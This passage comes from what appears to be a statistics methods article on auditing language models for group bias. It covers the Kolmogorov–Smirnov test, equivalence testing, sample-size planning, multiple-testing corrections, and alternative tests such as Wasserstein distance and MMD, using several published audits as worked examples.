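Gerszberg and colleagues also turned their p-values into a bias score that would work for hiring decisions, ratings and salaries alike, so that they could compare models and see whether a modified prompt reduced bias. The score is the average of 1 − p over all pairs of genders. (The printed formula counts each pair twice, which doubles the score.) They reasoned that a less biased model would give nearly identical distributions for each gender, and so a p-value of 1 and a score of zero.

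The reasoning fails because samples from an unbiased model still differ by chance. If there is no difference between the groups, every p-value from 0 to 1 is about equally likely, so 1 − p averages about one half. Two fair models could easily score 0.1 and 0.9. If a fair model runs with a baseline prompt and a modified one, the modified prompt will appear to reduce bias about half the time.

The score also depends on sample size. Here is the result for the same observed D of 0.05:

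| Outputs per group | p-value | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

An auditor could make any model with a small difference look almost maximally biased by collecting more data.

At 3,000 outputs per group, the score barely changes when a large gap grows or shrinks. When LLaMA 70B had to give reasons and also received the diversity statement, D for men's and women's salaries fell by about a quarter, from 0.120 to 0.089, though some of that fall could be chance. The p-value rose from 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the score was 1.000 both times. For GPT-4, asking for reasons reduced D from 0.029 to 0.018, and both values are typical of two samples from the same distribution. Yet the score fell from 0.84 to 0.31, which looks like a large improvement.

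Gerszberg and colleagues concluded that neither modification worked consistently. They may be right, but their score could not provide good evidence either way, because it is very sensitive to noise when gaps are small and barely changes when large gaps grow or shrink.

D would have served their purpose better. It has the same scale and a similar meaning for all three questions. For hiring decisions, it is the difference between the two hiring rates. For ratings and salaries, it is the largest difference in pass rates that any cut-off could produce. The D values would also have been comparable, since every prompt had the same number of answers per gender. Readers would still need the direction of each gap, the salary difference in dollars, and some indication of how much each figure could have varied by chance.

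### Confidence bands

Software usually reports no confidence interval for the KS test. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, explains in its guide that this is because the test does not compare any particular parameter, such as a mean or median. Analysts can still calculate confidence intervals for the curves and for the distance between them.

The basic tool is an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1956. Let Fₙ be the empirical distribution function of n independent outputs, and F the curve that unlimited outputs would give. For any distance ε,

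P(max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The original inequality had an unspecified constant in front, and Massart proved in 1990 that the constant can be 2. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 then gives ε = 1.358/√n. If the auditor draws one line ε above the empirical curve and another ε below it, the band between them contains the entire true curve at least 95 percent of the time, for any sample size and any distribution.

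For 100 outputs, the band extends 0.136 in each direction. If 30 of 100 salary offers are at or below $75,000, the model's true share of such offers is between 16 and 44 percent. The band covers every salary at once, so the auditor can look at the data before deciding which salary to discuss, but this also makes the band wider than an interval for a single salary. An auditor who chose $75,000 in advance could use an ordinary interval for a proportion, which would run from about 21 to 39 percent.

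The auditor could estimate the uncertainty in D by adding the margins of the two groups' bands, but this assumes that both curves are off by the maximum amount at once. Underwood and Paillusson's inequality is tighter. For two groups of size n, it guarantees that the sample D is within about 2.28/√n of the true distance at least 95 percent of the time.

With 3,000 outputs per group, the margin is 0.042. In the pronoun experiment, this puts the true distance between men's and women's salaries between 0.08 and 0.16 for LLaMA 70B, and between 0 and 0.07 for GPT-4. The bias score was meant for comparing models in this way. Because the intervals do not overlap, the audit supports the claim that LLaMA 70B had the larger gap, provided that the offers were close to independent.

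### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result does not show that a model treats two groups alike. With 14 outputs per group, even a D of 0.50 is not significant. A KS test can only reject equality or fail to reject it, although the abstract of *You've Changed* describes its KS tests as determining whether two distributions "are equivalent".

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first fixes a margin, the smallest true distance that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true distance is at least as large as the margin, so the auditor needs enough evidence to reject a difference that large. If there are too few data, the test fails to reject the null hypothesis and the auditor can't claim equivalence.

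For D there is a simple version of this test:

1. Suppose the true curves are furthest apart at some value x. In the samples, the gap at x is just a difference between two proportions, with a standard error of at most 0.71/√n.
2. The sample D is at least as large as the sample gap at x, because D is the largest gap anywhere.
3. So the sample D can fall far below the true distance only if the sample gap at x does too. It falls more than 1.16/√n below in at most about 5 percent of audits.
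4. The auditor can therefore conclude that the true distance is smaller than the margin if D + 1.16/√n is smaller than the margin.

The sum in the last step is an upper limit for the true distance, with about 95 percent confidence. It is lower than the top of Underwood and Paillusson's interval because it allows for error in only one direction.

Combining this test with the ordinary KS test separates four situations. The examples use a margin of 0.10:

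| Outputs per group | D | p-value | Upper limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.43 | Too little data to say |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.12 | The groups differ, perhaps by more than the margin |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 | No difference found, and any difference is below the margin |
| 22,000 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.02 | The groups differ, but by less than the margin |

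An auditor who looked only at the p-values would treat the first and third results alike, and the second and fourth.

The margin defines what counts as "equivalent", so the auditor has to justify it by its effects on people. With a D of 0.10, the least favourable cut-off could pass 10 percentage points fewer of one group. That might be tolerable for the length of a chatbot's replies but not for a tool that screens thousands of job applicants. Abdullah X's limit for a negligible effect, a tenth of a standard deviation, corresponds to a D of about 0.04 in bell-shaped data.

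The auditor also has to fix the margin before seeing the results. GPT-4's D of 0.029 with 3,000 offers per gender gives an upper limit of 0.05, so it would pass with a margin of 0.06, but passing would prove little if the auditor chose that margin after seeing the result.

### Choosing a sample size

The same reasoning lets an auditor plan how many outputs to collect. The starting point is the smallest gap that matters, not the gap the auditor expects to find. These sizes are approximate and assume equal groups of independent outputs and a significance level of 0.05:

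| Smallest gap that matters | Break-even size per group | 80% power to detect it, whatever the shape | 80% chance of ruling it out if there is no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,480 | 2,530 | 2,870 |
| 0.10 | 370 | 630 | 720 |
| 0.20 | 90 | 160 | 180 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |

The three columns use the formulas 3.7/D², 6.3/D² and 7.2/D², so halving the gap quadruples the number of outputs needed. The second formula allows for the worst case, in which the curves are far apart at only one value. If the difference is a shift in bell-shaped data, the break-even size is about enough. A permutation test is also a reasonable choice, since *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* proves a guarantee for the permutation test's power similar to the one for the test with Smirnov's threshold.

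The last column shows why small audits can't demonstrate fairness. With 100 outputs per group, the allowance of 1.16/√n is 0.116, so even a D of zero would not rule out a true distance of 0.10.

If outputs form clusters, the auditor needs more of them. Suppose a gap of 0.10 matters and the auditor collects 20 outputs per name, with a within-name correlation of 0.02. Each group then needs about 630 × (1 + 19 × 0.02), or 870 outputs, which means 44 names. Five names per group would not be enough, however many outputs the auditor collected for each, because their effective sample size stays below 250.

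## Testing many groups and features at once

Crossing four races with two genders gives eight groups, which make 28 pairs. An auditor who compares every pair on ten features for each of five models runs 28 × 10 × 5 = 1,400 KS tests. At a significance level of 0.05, about 70 would reject the null hypothesis even if every model treated every group alike.

The probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests is called the family-wise error rate. For m independent tests at significance level α, Rauba and colleagues give it as 1 − (1 − α)^m. They default to the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests:

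| Tests | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one, if independent | Corrected threshold for D, 100 outputs per group | Corrected threshold for D, 1,000 outputs per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.19 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.077 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 96% | 0.28 | 0.089 |
| 350 | 17.5 | almost 100% | 0.31 | 0.098 |
| 1,400 | 70 | almost 100% | 0.33 | 0.105 |

The threshold for D rises slowly with the number of tests because it depends on that number's logarithm. An auditor can recover the lost power by collecting more outputs. Rauba and colleagues give a formula under which keeping 80 percent power takes roughly twice as many outputs for 64 tests as for one, and roughly three times as many for 1,400.

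The paper does not mention any correction for its own table of personas, which has 72 tests. The table marks 18 results as significant at 0.05. Only two have p-values below 0.001, so at most two could pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/72, or about 0.0007.

### The 64 comparisons in the slogan audit

Yilmaz and Ashqar compared 16 audiences with the "any individual" baseline on four word lists, which makes 64 tests. If these were independent and ChatGPT wrote the same slogans for everyone, the chance of at least one false positive would be 96 percent. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.05/64, or 0.0008. With 100 slogans per audience, D would have to reach 0.28 instead of 0.19.

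The tests are not independent, because all 16 audiences share the same 100 baseline slogans. If those slogans happen to contain few financial words, many audiences will seem to get more of them. False positives therefore tend to occur together, although their expected number stays the same. For 16 comparisons of averages with one shared baseline, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37 percent, compared with 56 percent for independent tests. Tied word counts also make the standard KS formula reject less often than it should. So the 96 percent is an upper estimate, but the true figure is probably still far above 5 percent.

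### Four ways to correct p-values

Suppose an auditor tests five features and gets the p-values in the first column below. The other columns show the threshold each procedure applies, in bold where the procedure rejects the null hypothesis:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | **0.010** | **0.010** | **0.010** | **0.004** |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | **0.013** | **0.020** | 0.009 |
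| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | **0.030** | 0.013 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | **0.040** | 0.018 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

The **Bonferroni** correction compares each p-value with α/m, where m is the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α however the tests are related, because each test has at most an α/m chance of a false positive and those m chances add up to at most α.

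**Holm's method** compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), and so on, rejecting hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses, so an auditor who only needs a list of rejections has no reason to prefer Bonferroni.

**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejections. The auditor sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence.

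**Benjamini–Yekutieli** divides each of those thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.28 for five tests. The guarantee then holds under any dependence between the tests, but the smaller thresholds can reduce power. In the example, it rejects fewer hypotheses than Holm, even though Holm controls a stricter error rate.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, proved that Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate in large audits when the groups don't overlap or the outcome is yes or no. Their simulations included two tasks that didn't meet these conditions, and the false discovery rate still stayed well below the intended 10 percent. Their proof doesn't cover KS tests on every pair of groups, so Benjamini–Yekutieli is the safer choice for those tests.

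All four procedures require valid p-values, as *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) notes for Benjamini–Hochberg. None of them can fix p-values computed without accounting for clusters.

### Recounting the 108 salary p-values

The hiring audit by Gerszberg and colleagues has 108 KS p-values for salaries: 28 for each of the three pairs of genders in the pronoun experiment and 24 for the comparison of men's and women's names. About five would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, but 60 do.

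| Model | Tests | Below 0.05 | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 16 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Mistral | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 16 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 108 | 60 | 53 | 37 |

The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/108, or 0.00046, which leaves 37 results significant. Holm leaves the same 37, because the 38th smallest p-value is 0.0008 and would have to be below 0.0007. Benjamini–Yekutieli leaves 44.

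The audit's main finding still holds, because chance could not plausibly produce 37 results below that threshold if the p-values are roughly valid. But two of the LLaMA models account for 24 of the 37, and Gemini has none. Gemini's three results below 0.05 are weak evidence of any difference, especially because they are the smallest of 16 p-values.

Bonferroni discards over a third of the results that were significant before correction. The loss was similar in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which looks for bias in the internal workings of language models. Of its 162 initially significant results, 159 remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 109 after Bonferroni, which the paper calls "deliberately punitive" for 216 dependent tests.

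The outcome can also depend on which tests the auditor puts in the family. One of Mistral's p-values, 0.024 for women and non-binary candidates, passes Benjamini–Hochberg in the family of 108 because the many tiny p-values from other models relax the threshold. It fails if Mistral's 16 tests form their own family. Bonferroni can be less sensitive to this choice. Gerszberg and colleagues also published 160 p-values for hiring decisions and ratings. Adding these to the family, for a total of 268, reduces the number of significant salary results under Bonferroni only from 37 to 32.

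An auditor should therefore define the family of tests by the claim. For the claim that a particular model treats men and women differently, the family is every test of that model that could have supported the claim. If the claim is that at least one model does so, the family includes every such test on every model. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects within each comparison of word use but not across subject areas, models and measures, and it treats patterns across subject areas only as descriptive evidence. That caution is right because, with 20 separate families and no real differences, a 5 percent error rate in each gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive.

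### Using the largest D when features are correlated

Text features are often correlated. A longer reply tends to contain more long words, more verbs and more words from any dictionary. Bonferroni remains valid, but it is stricter than necessary because ten correlated features give chance fewer than ten separate opportunities. A permutation test on the largest D adjusts for this automatically:

1. Calculate D for each of the ten features.
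2. Shuffle the group labels, keeping all ten feature values of each output together.
3. Recalculate the ten values of D and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. For each feature, the corrected p-value is the share of recorded values at least as large as its real D, counting the real data as one of the shuffles.

If all ten features always rise and fall together, the largest D behaves like a single D, and the threshold with 100 outputs per group stays at about 0.19. If the features are independent, the threshold rises to about 0.24, as with Bonferroni. Real features fall in between, and the auditor doesn't need to estimate their correlations.

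The largest-D test is particularly useful when an audit has few names. With five names per group, a test that shuffles whole names cannot give a p-value below 0.008, so with a Bonferroni correction it cannot reject any hypothesis in a family of more than six tests. The largest-D test applies one threshold to the whole family, so it can still reject with five names per group, however many features are tested.

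Features with few possible values need an extra step. With 100 replies per group, a D of 0.12 can be significant for a yes-or-no feature but is unremarkable for a feature without ties. If both are in the family, the second feature will raise the cutoff for D, and the test will miss the difference in the first. The auditor can avoid this by converting each D to its own permutation p-value and recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest D.

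*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test 738 pairs of identities, such as "transgender" with "senior citizen". Some pairs had more than 20 times as many examples as others, so the paper put every distance on a common scale before taking the largest.

Their audit also shows that a correction for multiple testing doesn't fix a test of the wrong null hypothesis. They looked for combinations of identities that a model treats differently from what each identity alone would predict. Suppose a model rates women three points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher than Hindus on depression. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman's scores are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from a Hindu man's, further than either effect alone would put them. Many auditors would call this an intersectional bias, although the combination has no effect beyond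 the two separate ones.

Shuffling all the identity labels doesn't solve the problem, because it tests for any effect of identity, not just combined effects. When Rahul and colleagues used that shuffle on 150 synthetic datasets with no combined effects, it flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. They then tried a method that predicts each answer from the separate identities, randomly flips the sign of the difference between the answer and the prediction, and adds it back to the prediction. This keeps the separate effects and removes any combined ones. Used with a measure of distance from the prediction, this method flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per dataset.

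### Why Fisher's method fails

Fisher's method combines several p-values into one. For k independent tests whose null hypotheses are all true, the sum

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three independent p-values of 0.10 give a combined p-value of 0.03, because three mildly surprising results together are more surprising than one.

But the three features might be the number of words, letters and syllables in each reply. These are almost the same measurement, so three p-values of 0.10 are barely stronger evidence than one. Fisher's method still gives a combined p-value of 0.03. With three perfectly correlated features, its false positive rate at the 0.05 level is 12 percent, and with ten it is 21 percent.

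Dima and colleagues recognised this problem in *You've Changed* and applied Fisher's method only to word count, sentiment and a measure of vocabulary range, which they considered "arguably independent". Even these three may not be independent, since the paper notes that such vocabulary measures are sensitive to text length. The Bonferroni correction allowed them to use every feature without assuming independence, and it detected changes in their mixtures of texts as consistently as Fisher's method did. An auditor can still use Fisher's sum with correlated features by shuffling the group labels to get its p-value.

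When one feature is much better than the rest, combining features detects fewer changes than using that feature alone. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count alone detected 97 percent of the changes that affected 3 percent of texts, while both combined methods detected none. But an auditor would have to choose word count before seeing the results to benefit from this.

### Tests that readers never see

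A correction covers only the tests that the auditor counts. Suppose an auditor tries three sentiment scorers, four prompt wordings, two statistical tests and two ways of handling refusals, then publishes the combination with the smallest p-value. Readers see only one of the 48 tests. If all 48 were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 91 percent. The tests would share many outputs, so the true chance would be lower, but readers could not work it out.

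This can happen without any intent to mislead. An auditor might read some slogans, notice that "beautiful" appears in several written for women, add it to the dictionary and test the same slogans. The test will probably find a difference, because the auditor chose the word after seeing it in the women's slogans. Choosing a subgroup after looking at the results causes the same problem. *Measurement Under Selection* therefore treats methods that search for subgroups as sources of ideas, which the auditor has to validate separately.

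Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data. The auditor can search one half freely for subgroups, words or scorers, then test only the chosen ones on the other half. Human records are limited, so splitting them reduces power, but an auditor of a language model can usually generate new outputs for the second stage.

Prompt wording is harder to deal with because each new wording needs new outputs, and many audits use only one. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt to generate over 1.5 million fictional workers, and stated that their findings apply only to that way of asking. They corrected their regression tests for the false discovery rate, fitted each regression in three ways, and named the one they treated as primary. Readers can see these choices, but the correction does not show what another wording would have produced.

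### Running fewer tests

Instead of correcting a large family, an auditor can make it smaller.

**A primary test fixed beforehand** needs no correction for multiple testing, so it has the least strict significance threshold. Vohra and Ravikiran chose one question before collecting data: whether the difference between Black and White job applicants reverses when a model ranks candidates instead of rating them. They treated everything else as secondary and corrected 36 planned contrasts together. After seeing the first estimate, they added more hiring rankings, disclosed this, and kept the new result out of the planned family. A primary test suits an auditor investigating a specific complaint but is a poor way to search for unexpected harms.

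Comparing every group with one reference group reduces the number of pairs from 28 to seven and the number of tests from 1,400 to 350. With 100 outputs per group, this lowers the Bonferroni threshold only from 0.33 to 0.31. The threshold falls further if the auditor also makes the reference group larger, since every comparison uses it. With 800 outputs in total, giving the reference group about 220 and each other group about 83 lowers the uncorrected threshold from 0.19 to 0.175.

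Comparisons with a reference group don't test the other groups against each other. Yilmaz and Ashqar compared women's and men's slogans with the baseline, then drew conclusions about women and men. Even if only the women's slogans had differed significantly from the baseline, that would not have shown that they differed significantly from the men's. An auditor would have to test that pair directly.

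The auditor can run **one overall test first** to check whether any of the groups differ, for example by shuffling labels among all eight groups and recording the largest D over the 28 pairs. The auditor then tests individual pairs only if the overall test rejects. With three groups, such as the three genders in the hiring audit, the pairs need no further correction, because if exactly one group differs from the others, only one pair could produce a false positive. This does not work with eight groups. One group that really differs will usually make the overall test reject, and the other seven still form 21 pairs, which will produce about one false positive on average if tested without correction.

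A broad audit probably works best with a primary test for the most important question and a largest-D test for everything else. The primary test then has full power, and the auditor can still find differences that nobody predicted. If the combined false positive rate must be 5 percent, the auditor can split that 5 percent between the two tests.

### Does strict correction hide harm to small groups?

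Critics of strict correction can argue that a higher threshold hurts small groups most because they have the least data. Suppose an auditor has 30 outputs for one group and 1,000 for the reference group. Without correction, the KS test rejects at a D of about 0.25, but a Bonferroni correction for 64 tests raises this to 0.37. A real gap of 0.30 would probably be missed, and a developer might present the nonsignificant result as evidence of fairness.

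The objection is a good reason not to treat a non-significant result as reassuring, but it does not justify skipping the correction. If 20 of the 1,400 comparisons involve real differences and the tests have 80 percent power, uncorrected testing finds 16 of them along with 69 false positives. More than four in five of the apparent harms would be false, which makes it harder to identify and help the groups that the model really treats worse.

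As a compromise, Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate when flagging groups, since a false warning leads only to an unnecessary investigation. They control the stricter family-wise error rate when certifying that a group is treated acceptably, since a false certificate lets a harmful system into use.

They tried this on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They searched combinations of race, sex and age for groups whose members were wrongly labelled high-risk at least five percentage points more often than average. With the false discovery rate held at 10 percent, the method still flagged nearly every group of people under 25. When they instead compared how often people labelled high-risk did reoffend, it flagged White women under 25. Correcting for multiple tests therefore doesn't always hide harm to narrow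 groups.

Cherian and Candès also calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once, which show how little is known about a small group. The guarantee is for large samples, and in simulations with 100 to 400 data points, bounds meant to hold 90 percent of the time held in only 81 to 87 percent of trials. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also warns of the uncertainty in extremely small subgroups, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes tests that adapt to a group's size.

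For an auditor of a language model, a simpler remedy is often to generate more outputs for the small group, using more names if its outputs form clusters. This is much easier than finding more defendants. If the audit uses records of real conversations, or if few suitable names exist, the auditor can't do this and should report the upper limit for D alongside the p-value.

An auditor does not need to correct for multiple tests when certifying a whole model, provided that every group must pass its own equivalence test at the 0.05 level. The chance of wrongly certifying a model that harms some group is then at most 5 percent, because that group's own test would have to fail to detect the harm. However, a group with 30 outputs would almost never pass, so the developer would have to collect more data about it before getting a certificate.

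## Differences the test misses and tests that find them

With enough outputs, a KS test will detect any difference between two groups' distributions of a feature. The number required depends on the kind of difference, and another test sometimes requires far fewer. KS tests run on one feature at a time will miss a difference that appears only in how several features combine, however many outputs the auditor collects.

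### Shifts, spreads and tails

This table compares the KS test with Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. It shows roughly how many outputs per group each needs for 80 percent power at the 0.05 level:

| Difference between the groups | Welch | Mann–Whitney | KS | Test aimed at this difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average is 0.2 standard deviations higher | 390 | 410 | 600 | 390 (Welch) |
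| Same average, twice the standard deviation | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Under 140 | 25 (spread) |
| Toxic text in 1% and 3% of outputs | Depends on the scores | 13,000 | 11,000 | 770 (two proportions) |

The figures for averages and spreads assume that scores follow a bell curve. The figures for toxic text assume that toxic outputs score above all others and that the groups' scores are otherwise distributed alike.

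If one group's scores have twice the standard deviation of the other's but the same average, the two curves cross at the average and separate on either side. Above the average, they are furthest apart at the score where the narrower group's curve has reached 91 percent and the wider group's has reached 75 percent. D is therefore about 0.16, and the gap below the average is the same size in the opposite direction. With 140 outputs per group, the true gap reaches the threshold for significance, and power is already above 80 percent because the sample gap can cross the threshold on either side.

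An auditor who suspects a difference in spread can do much better than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test by measuring each score's distance from its group's median and comparing the groups' average distances with Welch's t-test. This requires about 25 outputs per group.

The KS test is weakest for rare events. If 1 percent of one group's outputs are toxic and 3 percent of the other's, D is 0.02, which reaches the significance threshold at about 9,200 outputs per group. A two-proportion test, which compares the rates directly, needs about 770 per group for 80 percent power.

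The KS test can miss differences near the end of the curve because it applies one threshold to the whole curve. Chance produces its largest gaps near the middle, where about half the scores lie on each side, so the threshold has to allow for those. With 770 outputs per group, the threshold is 0.069. Near the end of the curve, chance gaps are much smaller, and a gap of 0.02 is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The two-proportion test uses that smaller standard error, but the auditor has to decide what counts as toxic before seeing the results.

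### Other tests for a single feature

The warmth example from earlier had five replies per group, with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for group A and 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for group B. Each test reduces them to a different number:

| Test or distance | What it calculates | Warmth example |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Difference in averages, divided by its standard error | 0.22 / 0.188 = 1.17 |
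| Mann–Whitney | Share of A–B pairs in which B scores higher | 18/25 = 0.72 |
| KS | Largest gap between the curves | 0.4 |
| Kuiper | Largest gap in each direction, added together | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
| Cramér–von Mises | Sum of the squared gaps at all observed values | 0.68 |
| Anderson–Darling | The same sum, with more weight on the ends | 3.76 |
| Wasserstein | Area between the curves | 0.22 |

Welch's t-test divides the difference in averages by √(s₁²/n + s₂²/m), where s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations. It suits questions about averages, such as whether men receive higher pay offers on average. Islam used it to compare the formality and persuasiveness of messages aimed at men and women. It would miss the difference if a model wrote very forceful and very hesitant messages for one group and moderate ones for the other.

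The Mann–Whitney test checks whether one group's outputs tend to rank higher. If they don't, B's output should be higher in about half of the pairs made by taking one output from each group, counting ties as half. One enormous salary offer can change an average a great deal but has little effect on this share. If the calculation allows for ties, the test also suits ratings from 1 to 10, where the step from 4 to 5 may not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10. But it can miss differences in shape. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) compared a bell curve with a distribution that had the same average and variance but a different shape. Mann–Whitney performed worst of all the tests tried, and Kuiper's test performed best.

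The Cramér–von Mises test uses the whole curve, so many moderate gaps can count for more than one large gap. The Anderson–Darling test also divides each squared gap by H(1 − H), where H is the share of both groups' pooled scores at or below that value. *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (2025) gives both formulas. The divisor is 0.25 in the middle of the pooled scores but about 0.02 where only 2 percent of scores are higher, so a gap there gets nearly 13 times the weight of the same gap in the middle. In the toxicity example, the average Anderson–Darling statistic would reach its 0.05 threshold at roughly 2,100 outputs per group, compared with 9,200 for the KS test.

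Simulations in *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* suggest that the KS test is rarely the most powerful of these tests. With 50 values per group and a shift in the average, the KS and Kuiper tests were less powerful than the others, which were about as powerful as a t-test. When one group had twice the other's standard deviation, the Kuiper and Wasserstein tests did better than KS, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling. The paper's new test, DTS, combines the Wasserstein area with Anderson–Darling's weights and did better still. In one comparison of distributions with equal averages and variances, DTS detected the difference 71 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the Wasserstein test. This is good evidence for DTS in the cases simulated, although its inventor chose them. The paper's versions of Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling add up absolute gaps instead of squared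 ones, so the standard versions might rank slightly differently.

None of these tests suits categories that have no natural order. Suppose 40 percent of a model's profiles for group A are Christian, 30 percent unaffiliated and 30 percent of another religion, while the figures for group B are 30, 50 and 20 percent. D is 0.1 if the auditor lists the categories in that order, but 0.2 if "another religion" comes before "unaffiliated".

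A chi-square test avoids this problem. For each group and category, it takes the difference between the observed count and the count expected if both groups had the same distribution, squares it, and divides by the expected count. The statistic is the sum of these values. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025), models invented profiles of people. GPT-4o mini made 86.4 percent of 500 people with women's names Christian, but only 53.6 percent of 500 with men's names. The expected count is 350 Christians in each group, and the chi-square statistic is about 128, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 0.05 level. The paper instead tested each percentage against US population figures, which does not test whether the model treats men's and women's names alike.

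### The area between the curves

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one group's values would have to move, on average, to match the other group's distribution. For samples of equal size, an auditor can sort each group's values, pair them by rank, and average the absolute differences.

The Wasserstein distance is in the same units as the feature, so unlike D, it measures how far apart the two groups' values are. In the earlier example where the two groups' salary offers lay just on either side of $80,100, D is 1 but the Wasserstein distance is only about $100. For the earlier salary offers with equal averages, the distance is $10,800.

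However, a few extreme values can dominate the distance. If one of 100 offers were $10 million instead of $80,000, the distance could grow by about $99,000, while D could change by at most 0.01. The distance also depends on the scale, so using the logarithm of salary can change which of two models looks more biased.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this distance in an early audit of language models, *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening "My friend is a/an …, and we" with different occupations, generated 1,000 continuations each for "baker" and "accountant", and scored the sentiment of each continuation from 0 to 1. The continuations for "baker" were more positive, and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13.

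For scores from 0 to 1, this distance is the average gap in pass rates over all possible cut-offs, whereas D is the largest gap. Huang and colleagues chose the average so that their fairness measure wouldn't depend on a particular cut-off. The largest gap cannot be smaller than the average, so D for "baker" and "accountant" must have been at least about 0.13. With 1,000 outputs for each, a KS test would have given a p-value below one in a million.

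Huang and colleagues then extended the method to 10 countries, 29 occupations, and 17 men's and 17 women's names, with ten sentence openings for each category and three sentiment scorers. They averaged the distances between pairs of prompts that differed only in the country, occupation or name, and also measured how far each subgroup's scores were from those of all subgroups combined. The country figures overstate the typical difference, because they picked countries whose prompts tended to produce the most positive or most negative text.

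Huang and colleagues called a model fair if the distance was below a chosen tolerance, rather than testing the distance for significance, and retrained models to reduce it. In one check using human ratings of 50 sentences per prompt, retraining cut the distance between "designer" and "accountant" from 0.333 to 0.056. With samples that small, chance alone would typically produce a distance of about 0.06, so the retrained model might have had no remaining difference. But a small distance doesn't make a model good. One model that was retrained too strongly wrote almost the same irrelevant text about a sheriff as about a designer.

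An auditor who wants a p-value for a Wasserstein distance can shuffle the group labels and recalculate it, as with D.

### Features that match separately but not together

Suppose a model makes 100 job offers for each of two groups:

| Offer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Senior job at $90,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Senior job at $70,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Junior job at $90,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Junior job at $70,000 | 40 | 10 |

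In each group, half of the offers are for senior jobs, and half of all offers are at $90,000. D is therefore 0 for both seniority and salary, and no other single-feature test would find a difference. But 80 percent of group A's senior offers are at the higher salary, compared with 20 percent of group B's.

An auditor who thinks of this combination can compare salaries among senior offers only, or run a chi-square test on all four rows. Checking every combination becomes impractical with many features, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024.

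Extending the KS test to several features at once creates a similar problem. The curve would show the share of outputs at or below a given value on *every* feature. With ten independent features, only about one output in 1,024 is below the median on all of them, so the auditor would have very little data for estimating the curve there. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) gives this difficulty as the main reason KS, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests are less common for multidimensional data.

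### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole outputs using a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two outputs are:

MMD = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and MMD close to zero. As with other similarity scores, the auditor can get a p-value by shuffling the outputs between groups.

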